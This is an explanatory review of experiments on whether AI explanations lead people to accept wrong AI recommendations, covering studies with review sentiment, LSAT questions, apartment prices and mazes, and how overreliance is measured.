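# Do AI explanations make people rely too much on AI recommendations? The experimental evidence

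## What is overreliance, and why were explanations expected to reduce it?

Overreliance means accepting an AI's recommendation when it is wrong. A doctor planning a patient's care may see an AI's estimate of how likely the patient is to return to hospital, and a judge deciding bail may see an estimate of how likely the defendant is to reoffend. In both settings, the AI provides a recommendation, and a person makes the final decision and is responsible for it. The person is there partly to catch the AI's mistakes.

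One proposed remedy was to show people the AI's reasons along with its answer. Research on building such explanations is called explainable AI, and Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, describe it as an attempt to solve overreliance. Experiments have produced mixed results. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, found that explanations made people more likely to accept advice whether or not it was correct. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, found that explanations did reduce overreliance under some conditions.

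### The basic experiment

Most of the studies use variations of one design, which Fok and Weld (2023) summarize in two steps in *In Search of Verifiability*. An AI makes a recommendation on one case, sometimes with an explanation. A person then makes the final decision using the case, the recommendation and any explanation. The researchers know the right answer. If they randomly assign people to see the recommendation with or without an explanation, they can attribute a difference between the groups to the explanation.

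Bansal and colleagues, for instance, gave crowd workers (people who do small paid tasks online) 50 reviews of beers or books and asked whether each was mostly positive or mostly negative. One group worked alone. Another saw the AI's answer and a confidence score (the AI's estimated probability that its answer is right). Other groups also saw passages of the review highlighted as reasons for the answer. The researchers chose reviews on which the AI was right 84% of the time, close to unaided people's accuracy in a pilot (87% for beer, 85% for books). They paid an extra bonus only for accuracy above 90%, so copying every recommendation would not earn it.

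It matters that the person and the AI are similarly skilled, because if the AI is far better, the person does best by accepting every recommendation. Researchers then can't tell from a high score whether the person used good judgement or just followed the AI.

Many experimenters also plant the AI's errors. Vasconcelos and colleagues asked people to find the true exit of a maze from four candidates, with help from a simulated AI that was wrong on 6 of 30 test mazes in the easier sessions. Planting errors lets experimenters control how many there are and what they look like, but it makes the experiment somewhat less realistic.

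Studies also differ in when the advice appears. In the simplest version, the person sees it immediately. In the judge-advisor version, which comes from research on how people take advice from one another, the person first records an answer, then sees the advice and may revise. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies, 20 of which used this two-step procedure. Recording a first answer lets researchers see whether the advice changed anyone's mind, but committing to an answer may itself change how people treat the advice.

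### Four outcomes

Since the advice is right or wrong and the person accepts or rejects it, each decision falls into one of four cells.

| | Person accepts the advice | Person rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
| **Advice is wrong** | Overreliance | Appropriate reliance |

Appropriate reliance means avoiding both overreliance and underreliance, and it is easy to avoid one at the expense of the other. Someone can avoid overreliance by rejecting every AI recommendation, or underreliance by accepting every one.

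In this literature, reliance means what people do with an AI's recommendations, whereas trust is an attitude. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that people also rely on a system to save time or lighten their workload, so reliance and trust can differ. A questionnaire about trust is therefore a poor substitute for counting the recommendations people accept.

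The meaning of these counts depends on how many options the task has. With two options, a person who rejects a wrong recommendation is always correct, but with more options they may still choose wrongly. Buçinca and colleagues showed people a photograph of a meal and a list of about ten ingredients, and asked which one to remove. A participant could recognize that the AI's choice was wrong and still pick another wrong ingredient. The number of options also affects how often people would accept wrong recommendations by guessing. Someone guessing between two answers will accept half of them on average, while someone guessing among four maze exits will accept a quarter. An overreliance rate of 50% is therefore no higher than chance in the first task but twice the chance rate in the second.

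The larger aim of most of this work is complementary performance, in which a person and an AI together are more accurate than either alone. Bansal and colleagues note that even a much weaker partner can help if the two make mistakes on different cases, because the weaker partner may then spot the stronger one's errors.

### Kinds of explanation

A highlight explanation marks the parts of the input behind the recommendation, or the path to the recommended answer. In the beer reviews it coloured the words that had counted most towards "positive" or "negative". In the mazes it drew the route from the start to the proposed exit.

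A feature-based explanation lists the factors that most influenced the AI's recommendation. In Buçinca and colleagues' meal task, participants had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that had a similar flavour. Each suggested substitute appeared with two figures, the estimated reduction in carbohydrates and the similarity in flavour.

Some explanations are written. Bansal and colleagues wrote a sentence or two arguing for the recommended answer to each question from the American law school admission test. Vasconcelos and colleagues wrote out the route through the maze as a list of moves (left, up, right and so on), which a person had to map back onto the picture.

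Fok and Weld list several more kinds of explanation. For a refused loan, a rule-based explanation might be "refuse if income is below 20,000"; an example-based explanation would present a similar past applicant who failed to repay; and a counterfactual explanation would name a change, such as 5,000 more in income, that would have reversed the decision. Fok and Weld also count displays of uncertainty as explanations. Bansal and colleagues instead treated the confidence score as a simpler alternative that an explanation should outperform. This distinction seems more useful, because a confidence score gives the chance of an error without giving any reason for the answer.

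These examples differ in whether a person can use them to check the AI's answer. Anyone can trace a drawn route and see whether it crosses a wall. Highlighted words in a review are an estimate of what influenced the AI, and a reader who agrees with that estimate still does not know whether the answer is right.

### Why researchers expected explanations to help

Concern about deference to automation predates the current generation of AI. Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated aid's suggestions and ignore contradictory information from elsewhere, and early research on it dealt largely with aviation. Ibrahim and colleagues cite a 1997 typology by Parasuraman and Riley that describes "misuse" of automation (overreliance) and "disuse" (underreliance) as opposite failures.

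A recommendation without an explanation gives a person prone to such deference little to examine. If an AI only labels a review "positive", the reader can either accept the label or judge the whole review themselves. An explanation adds something to check. In one screen from the book-review study, the AI wrongly labels a review positive, with a confidence score of 62.7%, and the interface highlights the review's most positive sentence. A reader who compares that sentence with the rest can see that the praise is the exception and reject the label. Bansal and colleagues describe the general hope that people will become sceptical when an explanation doesn't "make sense". Vasconcelos and colleagues report the same intuition, that people who see an incorrect explanation will scrutinise the answer more carefully.

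An explanation can help someone correct a wrong AI recommendation only if the explanation has a visible flaw. The person must also read it closely enough to come across the flaw, recognise it as a flaw, and then find the correct answer.

Buçinca and colleagues doubted that people evaluate each explanation, because doing so takes effort, which people avoid. They suspected that people instead form a general impression of the AI's competence. Fok and Weld doubted that explanations reveal the AI's mistakes, because most explanations in the studies they surveyed describe how the AI reached its answer but don't give people a way to verify it.

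An explanation could also conceal the AI's error. If the interface highlights only the positive sentence at the top of a review, a reader may stop there and miss the negative ending, as Bansal and colleagues noted when discussing their pilot. Experiments were therefore needed to test whether highlights expose errors or hide them.

In early experiments on tasks from medical diagnosis to detecting fake reviews, people with an AI and its explanations were more accurate than people alone. But Bansal and colleagues noticed that the AI alone would have done even better. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time, people with the AI 75%, and the AI alone 87%. Participants in that study could have improved simply by accepting more of the AI's recommendations, without getting better at spotting its errors.

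### How average accuracy can hide missed errors

The arithmetic behind this is short. Let *p* be the AI's accuracy, the share of cases on which its advice is right. In a task with two options, a person is correct after accepting right advice or rejecting wrong advice, so

accuracy = *p* × (share of right advice accepted) + (1 − *p*) × (share of wrong advice rejected).

Now add explanations, and suppose that they change how much of each kind of advice people accept. Subtracting the old accuracy from the new gives

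change in accuracy = *p* × (rise in acceptance of right advice) − (1 − *p*) × (rise in acceptance of wrong advice).

An invented example shows how the two terms can pull apart. The AI is right in 80 of 100 cases.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted (of 80) | 64 | 72 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted (of 20) | 10 | 14 |
| AI errors caught (of 20) | 10 | 6 |
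| Correct decisions (of 100) | 74 | 78 |

Acceptance of right advice rises by 10 percentage points, from 80% to 90%. Acceptance of wrong advice rises by 20 points, from 50% to 70%. The change in accuracy is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20, or 4 points. A study that published only the last row would report that explanations helped, although the person now catches 6 of the AI's errors where they used to catch 10. (The person also still falls short of the AI alone, which scores 80.)

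The average accuracy of people's decisions improves because right advice is much more common than wrong advice. If the AI is right 80% of the time, acceptance of wrong advice can rise by up to four percentage points for every point that acceptance of right advice rises before the average falls. If it is right 95% of the time, the limit is 19 points. So the more accurate the AI is, the less the average reflects how people respond to its errors.

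Whether the explanations in the table helped overall depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. They prevented 8 needless rejections but led the person to accept 4 more wrong answers. If accepting a wrong answer does more than twice the harm of rejecting a right one, the person was better off without the explanations. That is easy to imagine when the mistake is a missed tumour, but less so when it is a misclassified beer review.

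An experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found a similar pattern. Explanations raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance by 2 to 4 percentage points, but people overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7% of the time) as without them (40.0%), a difference well within what chance could produce.

Counting how often people follow the AI does not solve the problem either. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) describes an AI that is right two-thirds of the time and a person who follows it two-thirds of the time. The person's accuracy is 100% if they reject exactly the wrong recommendations, but 33% if they reject only correct ones.

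### Two ways to define overreliance

Researchers therefore look at wrong recommendations separately, and they define overreliance in two ways. The more common definition, used by Vasconcelos and colleagues and by Buçinca and colleagues, is the share of wrong recommendations that people accept. In the invented example, overreliance by this definition is 50% without explanations and 70% with them.

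The other definition of overreliance is the accuracy people lose on those cases compared with working unaided. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study of fact-checking, uses this definition. It compares the errors people make when the AI assistant reaches the wrong verdict with the errors other people make on the same material without assistance. A person who would have made the same mistake alone counts as overreliant under the first definition but not under the second, because the AI did not reduce their accuracy.

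In the meal experiment, when the explanation appeared together with the suggestion, participants followed 64% of the AI's wrong suggestions about which ingredient to remove. They chose the right ingredient on 8% of the meals where the AI was wrong, compared with 49% for people who had no AI.

Some studies with a two-step procedure define overreliance even more narrowly. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), for example, distinguishes four reliance outcomes and uses the term "overreliance" only when a person first answered correctly and then switched to the AI's wrong answer.

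These figures can't isolate the effect of explanations without a comparison group that saw the same recommendations unexplained. The meal experiment reported no such group. Its 64% measures how far people followed recommendations that came with explanations, so we can't tell whether they would have followed them less without the explanations.

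## Do explanations make people accept wrong advice from prediction models?

The experiments that shaped this debate date from 2018 to 2022 and used prediction models, which output a label or a number and can't answer questions about it. Several researchers reported that explanations made people more accurate, but the AI in their experiments was usually far more accurate than the people it advised, so people could improve just by copying it.

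### When copying the AI pays

Lai and Tan (2018), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, asked crowd workers whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The genuine reviews came from TripAdvisor, and other crowd workers had written the fakes. The AI was a simple classifier that adds up a weight for each word. In each condition, 80 people judged 20 reviews each.

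| What people saw with the review | Share of correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.1% |
| The AI's answer | 61.9% |
| The AI's answer and two similar reviews, one genuine and one fake | 69.7% |
| The AI's answer and highlighted words | 72.5% |
| The AI's answer and a statement that it is about 87% accurate | 74.6% |
| *The AI alone* | *87.0%* |

Both kinds of explanation raised people's accuracy well above what they achieved with the AI's answer alone. So did telling them that the AI was good at the task, without giving any reasons for its answer.

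People who saw highlighted words followed the AI 78.7% of the time and were right on 72.5% of the reviews. If they had followed the same share of recommendations but picked them at random, they would have been right on 71.2% (0.87 × 0.787 + 0.13 × 0.213). This suggests that the improvement in their accuracy came almost entirely from how often they followed the AI, and very little from choosing well when to follow it.

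Lai and Tan also showed one group randomly highlighted words. That group followed the AI 73.4% of the time, significantly more often than people who saw no highlights. The real highlights had a larger effect, so people did respond to their content. But highlighted words are hard to interpret. One participant noticed that "my" and "I" were common in the fake review used as a training example, and looked for the same pattern elsewhere. People in every condition followed right advice somewhat more often than wrong advice, but the difference was statistically significant only for the groups with random highlights or the accuracy statement.

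Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, re-examined these results and noticed that every kind of added information made people more willing to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong. This still improves average accuracy when the AI is this much better than its users.

Bansal and colleagues tabulated eight earlier results, on tasks from quiz questions to loan defaults, and in each one the AI alone did better than the person and the AI together. In a study of apartment prices, for example, people working alone missed the true price by $331,000 on average, people with a model's help by $232,000, and the model alone by $200,000. (For the fake reviews, their table uses the 74.6% scored by the group that saw the accuracy statement but no explanation. The best group with explanations scored 72.5%, also far below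 the AI.) *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (2021) lists about a dozen studies with the same outcome.

### When the person is about as accurate as the AI

Bansal and colleagues matched the AI's accuracy to people's so that copying the AI would be a poor strategy. The AI scored 84% on the beer and book reviews and 65% on 20 questions from the law school admission test (LSAT), where people in a pilot scored 67%. The study had 1,626 crowd workers, about 100 in each condition. They learned immediately after each item whether they had been right.

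A participant who always agreed with the AI could not earn the extra bonuses on the reviews, but would have earned the smaller LSAT bonuses, which started at 30% and 50% accuracy. The largest LSAT bonus required 85%.

Every group with the AI's help saw its answer and confidence score, and all but one of them also saw explanations of one of these types:

- A top-answer explanation gave reasons only for the recommended answer.
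- A top-two explanation also gave reasons for the runner-up. On a review, it marked the words that pointed to "positive" in one colour and those that pointed to "negative" in another.
- An adaptive explanation covered only the recommended answer when the AI was confident, and both answers when it was not.

Software chose the highlighted words by estimating how much each one had influenced the classifier. Participants in a pilot had complained about the quality of such highlights, so one researcher also picked phrases by hand for another group, as a rough upper limit on how good the highlights could be. For the LSAT questions, the researchers condensed a preparation book's reasons for the correct answers and wrote equally concise arguments for the wrong ones.

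On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time. With the AI's answer and confidence score, they were right 89% of the time, which was better than either people or the AI alone. When they also saw an explanation of the AI's top answer, they were right 88% of the time, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the other two tasks, people with the AI also did better than either alone, and explanations added no measurable improvement. Hand-picked highlights didn't significantly improve accuracy either, but on the beer reviews, 70% of people who saw them in adaptive form rated the AI's help as useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the confidence score.

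The averages combine two opposite effects. Top-answer explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right, but less accurate on the beer reviews and the LSAT questions when it was wrong. Each person saw 42 right and 8 wrong recommendations on the reviews, so accepting one more right and one more wrong recommendation would leave the score unchanged but raise overreliance by 12.5 percentage points.

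This split is the main evidence for the claim that explanations make people accept advice whether or not it is correct. It is somewhat weaker than the evidence on overall accuracy, because Bansal and colleagues report statistical tests for the overall scores but base their account of the split on comparing the groups' averages.

### The exception on the book reviews

The paper's abstract states the finding without qualification, but one of the three tasks showed the opposite. When the AI was wrong about a book review, people with top-answer explanations were 5% more accurate than people with only the confidence score. Each person saw only eight wrong recommendations, so the difference is less than half a review per person.

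Bansal and colleagues offer a tentative reason. Most of the AI's errors on the book reviews were on items that most people got right when working alone. Fewer of its errors on the other two tasks were this easy to spot. Participants may have seen the AI make obvious mistakes and learned to rely on it less, despite the persuasive effect of the explanations. Consistent with this, in a sample of written comments, 30% of people in the book-review task said they had mostly ignored the AI, compared with 23% for beer reviews and 11% for the LSAT. One person had followed the AI's advice for a few rounds and stopped after two incorrect answers.

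If this account is right, the feedback after each item protected people. Participants who accepted a wrong label found out seconds later, but a judge who accepts a wrong estimate of a defendant's risk may find out years later or never, and would have much less chance to learn the same lesson. The account doesn't explain why people with explanations did better than people with only a confidence score, who saw the same mistakes and received the same feedback. Bansal and colleagues say that other differences between the tasks, such as the number of possible answers, need study.

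The comments also suggest that few people used explanations to check the AI. Among those who mentioned using the explanations, 17% in the review tasks said they used them to check the AI's decisions. Only 2% said so in the LSAT task, where the researchers note that checking takes more work. More people used the highlights to read faster (27% on the beer reviews and 32% on the book reviews). A person who reads only the highlighted words is likely to miss whatever the AI missed.

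### Do people see doubt in an explanation?

Even if people can't tell from an explanation that an answer is wrong, they might be able to tell that it is doubtful. Zhang and colleagues describe how a feature-based explanation could show this. When the AI's confidence is high, a few factors push strongly towards its answer, but when confidence is low, a reader may see that no factor stands out and become wary.

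The researchers tested the idea on records from the 1994 US census. Participants saw eight facts about a person, such as age, occupation and marital status, and judged whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. They gave their own answer, saw the AI's, and chose between the two if they differed. The researchers deliberately included many cases on which the AI was unsure, which lowered its accuracy to 75%. People alone were right about 65% of the time.

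An initial experiment with 72 people tested confidence scores. Without a score, people switched to the AI's answer about equally often whatever its confidence, but with a score, they switched much more often when its confidence was above 80%. People used the scores sensibly, but their final decisions were no more accurate. The cases the AI was unsure about were also hard for people, so those who rejected a doubtful answer had no better one.

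Nine more people then saw a bar chart instead of the score. The chart showed how far each fact had pushed the AI towards predicting a high or low income. These people switched to the AI's prediction equally often however confident the AI was, as did people who saw neither chart nor score. They apparently didn't take evenly balanced bars as a warning that the AI was unsure.

This is weak evidence that explanations have no effect. A comparison between groups of nine can detect only a large effect. The researchers also recruited these nine people separately and compared them with groups from the earlier experiment, rather than randomly assigning people to see the chart. All participants, including those without the chart, saw how many people in ten with the same age, job and so on earned over $50,000, so the comparison group already had some of the information in the chart.

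Bansal and colleagues' adaptive explanations made the AI's uncertainty more explicit by also giving reasons for a second answer whenever its confidence was low. People who saw these explanations agreed with the AI less often in those cases than people who saw reasons only for its top answer, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly.

It is hard to gain much this way. On the reviews, the second argument appeared in the 25 cases where the AI was less confident, which included seven of its eight errors. But the AI was right in the other 18, so someone who became equally suspicious of all 25 recommendations would reject more correct ones than wrong ones. To benefit, people had to work out which of the doubtful recommendations were wrong. They also had to catch the AI's one high-confidence error without any warning. On the LSAT, once they had spotted a wrong recommendation, they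 still had to choose the right answer from those left.

### Can people spot a large error if they see how the model works?

The highlights and bar charts were estimates of what had influenced an AI, so they could have failed because the estimates were poor. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) avoided this problem by using a model simple enough to show in full. The researchers ran four experiments with 3,800 people in total and registered their hypotheses before each one.

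Participants estimated the prices of apartments in one New York neighbourhood with the help of a model that added up fixed amounts, including $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. Some participants saw these amounts next to each of the model's estimates, while others saw only the estimates. The researchers also varied whether the model used two features of the apartment or eight. Everyone saw the same apartments and model estimates, so any difference between the groups came from how the researchers presented the model.

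The important test used an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model priced it much too high because it added $350,000 for each bathroom and ignored how few bedrooms there were. The formula showed the cause of the error, but people who could see the formula stayed closer to the model's inflated price than people who couldn't. The result held in a second experiment, where the researchers divided the prices by ten in case New York prices had confused people.

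On ordinary apartments, people who saw the simple two-feature formula followed the model no more closely than people who saw only the eight-feature model's estimates. In the beer reviews, by contrast, explanations increased acceptance of both right and wrong advice. The formula seems to have made people worse at noticing one strange case, but it didn't make the model more persuasive in general.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected information overload, with people too busy with the numbers in the formula to notice the odd combination of rooms. Another possible cause is that participants in the first two experiments had to guess the model's prediction before giving their own price. People who could see the two-feature formula guessed well, but the model's prediction for this apartment was too high, so their guesses were too high as well and may have raised their final prices.

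In the fourth experiment, the researchers dropped the guessing step, and people who saw the formula again stayed closer to the inflated estimates, so the guesses could not have been the whole cause. The researchers also showed half of the participants a red message saying that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Among those participants, seeing the formula no longer made a significant difference. That supports the overload account, but the message also asked people to consider the unusual layout when making their predictions, so it may have worked partly as a hint that the estimate was off.

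The third experiment gave a different result. People priced all twelve apartments before they knew that there would be a model, and then saw its estimates and could revise. Here the researchers also measured the "weight of advice", which is how far people moved towards the model as a share of the distance between their first price and the model's:

weight of advice = |final price − first price| ÷ |model's price − first price|.

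Someone who starts at $1.0 million, sees an estimate of $1.4 million and settles on $1.2 million has a weight of advice of 0.5. On ordinary apartments, the weight of advice was about the same for the simple visible formula and the complex hidden one. On the apartment with three bathrooms, people corrected the error equally well whether or not they saw the formula. The researchers suggest that people who had already priced the apartment themselves were more likely to have noticed its layout.

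### Different comparisons, different results

In *Are Explanations Helpful?*, Wang and Yin (2021) tested more kinds of explanation than any of these other studies. They asked 782 people whether defendants would reoffend within two years, and 561 people whether spruce or fir was the main kind of tree in a patch of forest. A control group saw only the model's prediction. Each of the other groups also saw one of two feature-based explanations, similar past cases, or the changes to a case that would have reversed the prediction. Participants gave their own answer before seeing the model's.

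The effects differed widely between the reoffending and forest tasks. In a pilot, 83% of people had said they knew more about reoffending than about forests. Where people knew little about the subject, many of the explanations met none of the researchers' three criteria, which were helping people understand the model, recognize its uncertainty, and match their trust to its correctness. These results do not support a general rule that explanations either increase or reduce overreliance.

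The effect also depends on the kind of explanation. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* describes a pilot in which 121 people decided whether to approve loan applications. Some saw how much profit or loss the AI predicted for each choice. They tended to follow its recommendations more than people who saw no explanation or who saw which factors had most influenced the AI. The increase was largest when the recommendation was wrong.

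| Study | What the comparison group saw | Did people first give their own answer? | Effect of explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lai and Tan | The AI's answer | No | More acceptance of right and wrong advice |
| Bansal and colleagues, beer reviews and LSAT | The AI's answer and confidence score | No | Lower accuracy when the AI was wrong |
| Bansal and colleagues, book reviews | The AI's answer and confidence score | No | Higher accuracy when the AI was wrong |
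| *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes* | The AI's answer, or that answer with a feature-based explanation | No | More acceptance, mostly of wrong advice |
| Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, experiments 1, 2 and 4 | The model's estimate without its formula | No | Less correction of a large error |
| Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, experiment 3 | The model's estimate without its formula | Yes | No detectable difference |
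| Zhang and colleagues | The AI's answer | Yes | No detectable difference, with nine people per group |
| Wang and Yin | The AI's answer | Yes | Different on the two tasks |

When the comparison group saw only the AI's answer, an increase in acceptance may have little to do with the reasons in the explanation, because any extra detail may make advice look more credible. Lai and Tan found that acceptance increased when people saw random highlights, and also when they were told the AI was about 50% accurate, which is no better than guessing on a question with two answers. Bansal and colleagues made a more demanding comparison, because their group without explanations also saw a useful extra detail, the AI's confidence score. Their result shows what reasons add to a confidence score, but not what they add to a recommendation alone, since no group in their experiment saw only a recommendation.

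The table also suggests that it matters whether people see the advice before or after giving their own answer. Except in the book reviews, explanations increased reliance on wrong advice whenever people saw the advice before deciding. The studies in which people answered first found no difference or mixed results. The apartment experiments are the best evidence for this, because the researchers, the model and most of the apartments stayed the same. But the third experiment changed the practice as well as the order. Its participants practised on three apartments instead of ten and never saw the model during practice, so they had less time to form an opinion of it before the test.

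## When do explanations help people catch AI errors?

In most of the experiments with prediction models, checking the AI with the explanation saved little work. Someone who wants to know whether a beer review is positive can read the review about as quickly as they can assess the words the explanation highlights. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that this is why explanations so often failed to reduce overreliance. In their view, people will use an explanation to look for mistakes if that is much easier than doing the task themselves.

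### Accept, check or do the task alone

Vasconcelos and colleagues borrow from behavioural economics the idea that people weigh the effort of thinking against what they gain by it, often without noticing. A person with a recommendation can accept it, check it, or ignore it and do the task alone. Accepting takes almost no effort but sometimes gives a wrong answer. If checking takes as much effort as the task itself, many people will accept the recommendation. The researchers point out that people don't always defer to software; few would use a suggested automatic reply for an important email to their boss.

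The researchers state their account in words. A simple inequality, which is not in their paper, makes the trade-off easier to see. Let *q* be the chance, as the person sees it, that the recommendation is wrong. Let *d* be the chance that checking finds the error if there is one, *L* the loss from accepting a wrong answer, and *c* the cost of checking in time and effort. Someone who accepts without checking expects to lose *q* × *L*. Someone who checks pays *c* and still misses some errors, so they expect to lose *c* + *q* × (1 − *d*) × *L*. Checking is the better choice when

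*q* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

This leaves out the work of finding the right answer after rejecting a wrong one, and the risk of rejecting a right answer.

Without an explanation, checking often means doing the whole task, so *c* is high. An explanation is supposed to lower *c*, but it can also change the other side of the inequality. If it draws attention to the wrong things, *d* falls, and the person checks without finding anything. If it sounds plausible, *q* may fall, and the person may stop checking even though checking has become easier.

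The inequality also implies that accepting advice unchecked is sometimes sensible. Fok and Weld imagine a person who is right 60% of the time and an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. If the person is unsure and accepts an AI answer that turns out to be wrong, the usual definition counts this as overreliance. Fok and Weld prefer a "strategy-graded" definition, which judges people by whether they could expect the AI to do better than they would. By that standard, the number of errors a person accepts doesn't show whether they were careless.

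### Five experiments with mazes

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account with the four-exit mazes because they could vary the effort of solving a maze separately from the effort of checking the AI's answer. Easy mazes were 10 by 10 squares, medium ones 25 by 25 and hard ones 50 by 50. The simulated AI was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people managed alone in pilots. The explanation gave the true path when the AI was right and a path that went through a wall when it was wrong.

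Participants practised alone and then with the AI, and learned after each practice maze whether they had been right. They got no feedback during the test. The researchers tried to keep trust from affecting the results by always calling the system "the AI" and its answers "suggestions", and by never stating its accuracy. They were trying to hold *q* steady in the inequality while changing *c* and *L*.

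| Study | New participants | What the researchers varied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 340 | Size of maze; highlighted path or no explanation | Highlights reduced overreliance in hard mazes, with no clear effect in easy or medium ones |
| 2 | 170 | Written list of moves, compared with Study 1's highlights | More overreliance with written lists than with highlights |
| 3 | 31 | How plainly the highlights showed a wall crossing | No overreliance when the path changed colour at the wall |
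| 4 | 114 | Bonus of $0.01 or $0.50 per correct answer | Less overreliance with the larger bonus |
| 5 | 76 | Pay offered for mazes with and without explanations | People gave up more pay for highlights than for written lists |

The main result is for hard mazes, where a highlighted path lets a person check the AI's exit by following one line instead of searching a large maze. The effect appeared again in Study 4 with new participants.

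The published estimate of this effect in Study 1 is 1.74, which is most likely a difference in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds of accepting a wrong answer). The paper's appendix doesn't give the scale of its statistical models, but percentage points can be ruled out because another estimate has an interval that runs up to 154, and two percentages can't differ by more than 100. If the scale is log-odds, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were about 5.7 times as high without highlights as with them. The difference in percentage points depends on how many wrong answers people accepted without highlights. If they accepted half without highlights, they would accept about 15% with them. If they accepted 80% without highlights, they would accept about 41% with them.

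Vasconcelos and colleagues interpret the results for smaller mazes as further support, at least for the easy ones. A 10 by 10 maze takes little effort to solve, so a highlighted path saves little effort. They had expected highlights to help in medium mazes too, and suggest that these were not hard enough. This evidence is weaker than the table suggests, because the effect could plausibly be anywhere from −1.7 to 2.2 in easy mazes and from −0.3 to 2.1 in medium ones. Both ranges include 1.74, so highlights may have worked just as well in the smaller mazes, and the study was too small to tell. It did clearly show that, without explanations, people accepted many more wrong answers in medium mazes than in easy ones.

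#### Making the explanation harder or easier to check

The written lists gave the same paths as the highlights but took more effort to check. In both medium and hard mazes, people who saw the lists accepted more wrong answers than people who saw the highlights. The list group did about as badly as people who saw no explanation.

The researchers found no sign that the written lists raised overreliance on the mazes above the level with no explanation. This is evidence against the idea that any explanation makes people trust the AI more simply by being there. But the researchers recruited the people who saw written lists separately, after Study 1, instead of randomly assigning people to different kinds of explanation, so some of the difference between the groups could come from who took part.

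Study 3 made the AI's mistakes as obvious as possible. The highlighted path stopped where it met a wall for 16 people, and continued in blue after the wall for another 15. The people who saw the blue line accepted none of the AI's wrong answers, but they made only about 45 decisions on wrong answers, three per person, so the true acceptance rate could easily be a few per cent.

The blue line appeared only when the AI was wrong, and participants had practised with feedback, so they could learn that blue meant a mistake without following the path. A real system that could mark its own errors this reliably would have no need to recommend the wrong answer. The result is best read as a lower limit on overreliance, which can disappear when checking takes almost no effort and never fails. The group whose path stopped at the wall saw something closer to a real explanation. They accepted fewer wrong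 answers than people with no explanation, but with 16 people the study couldn't establish whether they did better than people with ordinary highlights.

#### Paying people to be right

In Study 4, each person earned a bonus of one cent per correct answer on half of the mazes and 50 cents on the other half. The larger bonus reduced overreliance, with an estimated effect of 0.93. If this too is a difference in log-odds, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were about 2.5 times as high with the small bonus. Better explanations, in the form of highlights, reduced overreliance more, with an estimated effect of 2.47.

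We can use the inequality to estimate how much time each bonus made it worth spending on a check. The AI was wrong in about a quarter of these mazes. If checking always finds the error, it is worth 12.5 cents when a correct answer earns 50 cents, or about 38 seconds of work at the study's basic pay of $4 for 20 minutes. With the one-cent bonus, checking is worth a quarter of a cent, or less than a second, and nobody can trace a path through a 50 by 50 maze that fast. Money alone therefore gave people on the small bonus no reason to check, nor anyone in the first three studies, which paid no bonus. Because highlights helped in those three studies as well, people must also have wanted to be right, or enjoyed the mazes, as a few of them said they did.

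Study 5 measured how much pay people would give up for an explanation. Participants repeatedly chose between a maze that paid 100 credits without an explanation and one that paid less, starting at 50 credits, but came with an explanation. The researchers lowered the second offer when people took it and raised it when they refused, to find the amount at which people had no preference. The difference between that amount and 100 credits is what the explanation was worth to them. People gave up about 17 credits more for highlights in medium mazes than in easy ones, and about 19 credits more for highlights than for written lists. In the medium mazes, 19 credits were worth about two cents.

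This is the weakest of the five studies. Vasconcelos and colleagues sometimes describe the 100-credit option as working with the AI's answer alone and sometimes as working without the AI. Their printed formula for changing the offer also doesn't match their description, since it raises the offer from 25 to 37.5 credits after a person has taken the explanation twice in a row. And people may pay for an explanation because it helps them finish sooner, whether or not they use it to look for mistakes.

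### What made the mazes a favourable case

Every wrong explanation in the mazes contained an illegal move that anyone could see. A person who followed the line to the end would reach the mistake, so *d* was close to 1. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that real systems rarely offer explanations like this. For example, the words an AI highlights in a review can look reasonable even when its answer is wrong.

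The researchers had first tried a more ordinary task in two studies, where people answered questions about one or five paragraphs from Wikipedia and the explanation highlighted the AI's answer in the text. There seemed to be no large effect, so the researchers stopped early and did not publish the figures. They suspect that even five paragraphs were too easy. Among people given five paragraphs and no explanation, at least 7 of 17 in one study and 17 of 57 in the other wrote that they had skimmed the text or searched for the answer.

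That suspicion is reasonable, but whenever an explanation doesn't help, one can say that it didn't make checking easy enough. The account is testable only if researchers measure the effort of checking separately, for instance by timing people, and predict the result beforehand. In the five maze studies, the researchers predicted most of the results, and they registered their predictions for four of the studies.

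Designers have few techniques for producing explanations that are much quicker to check than the task is to do. *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023) quotes Vasconcelos as saying, "Maybe we need to build some." The article comes from Stanford HAI, the university institute to which two of the researchers belong.

### Can the person verify the answer?

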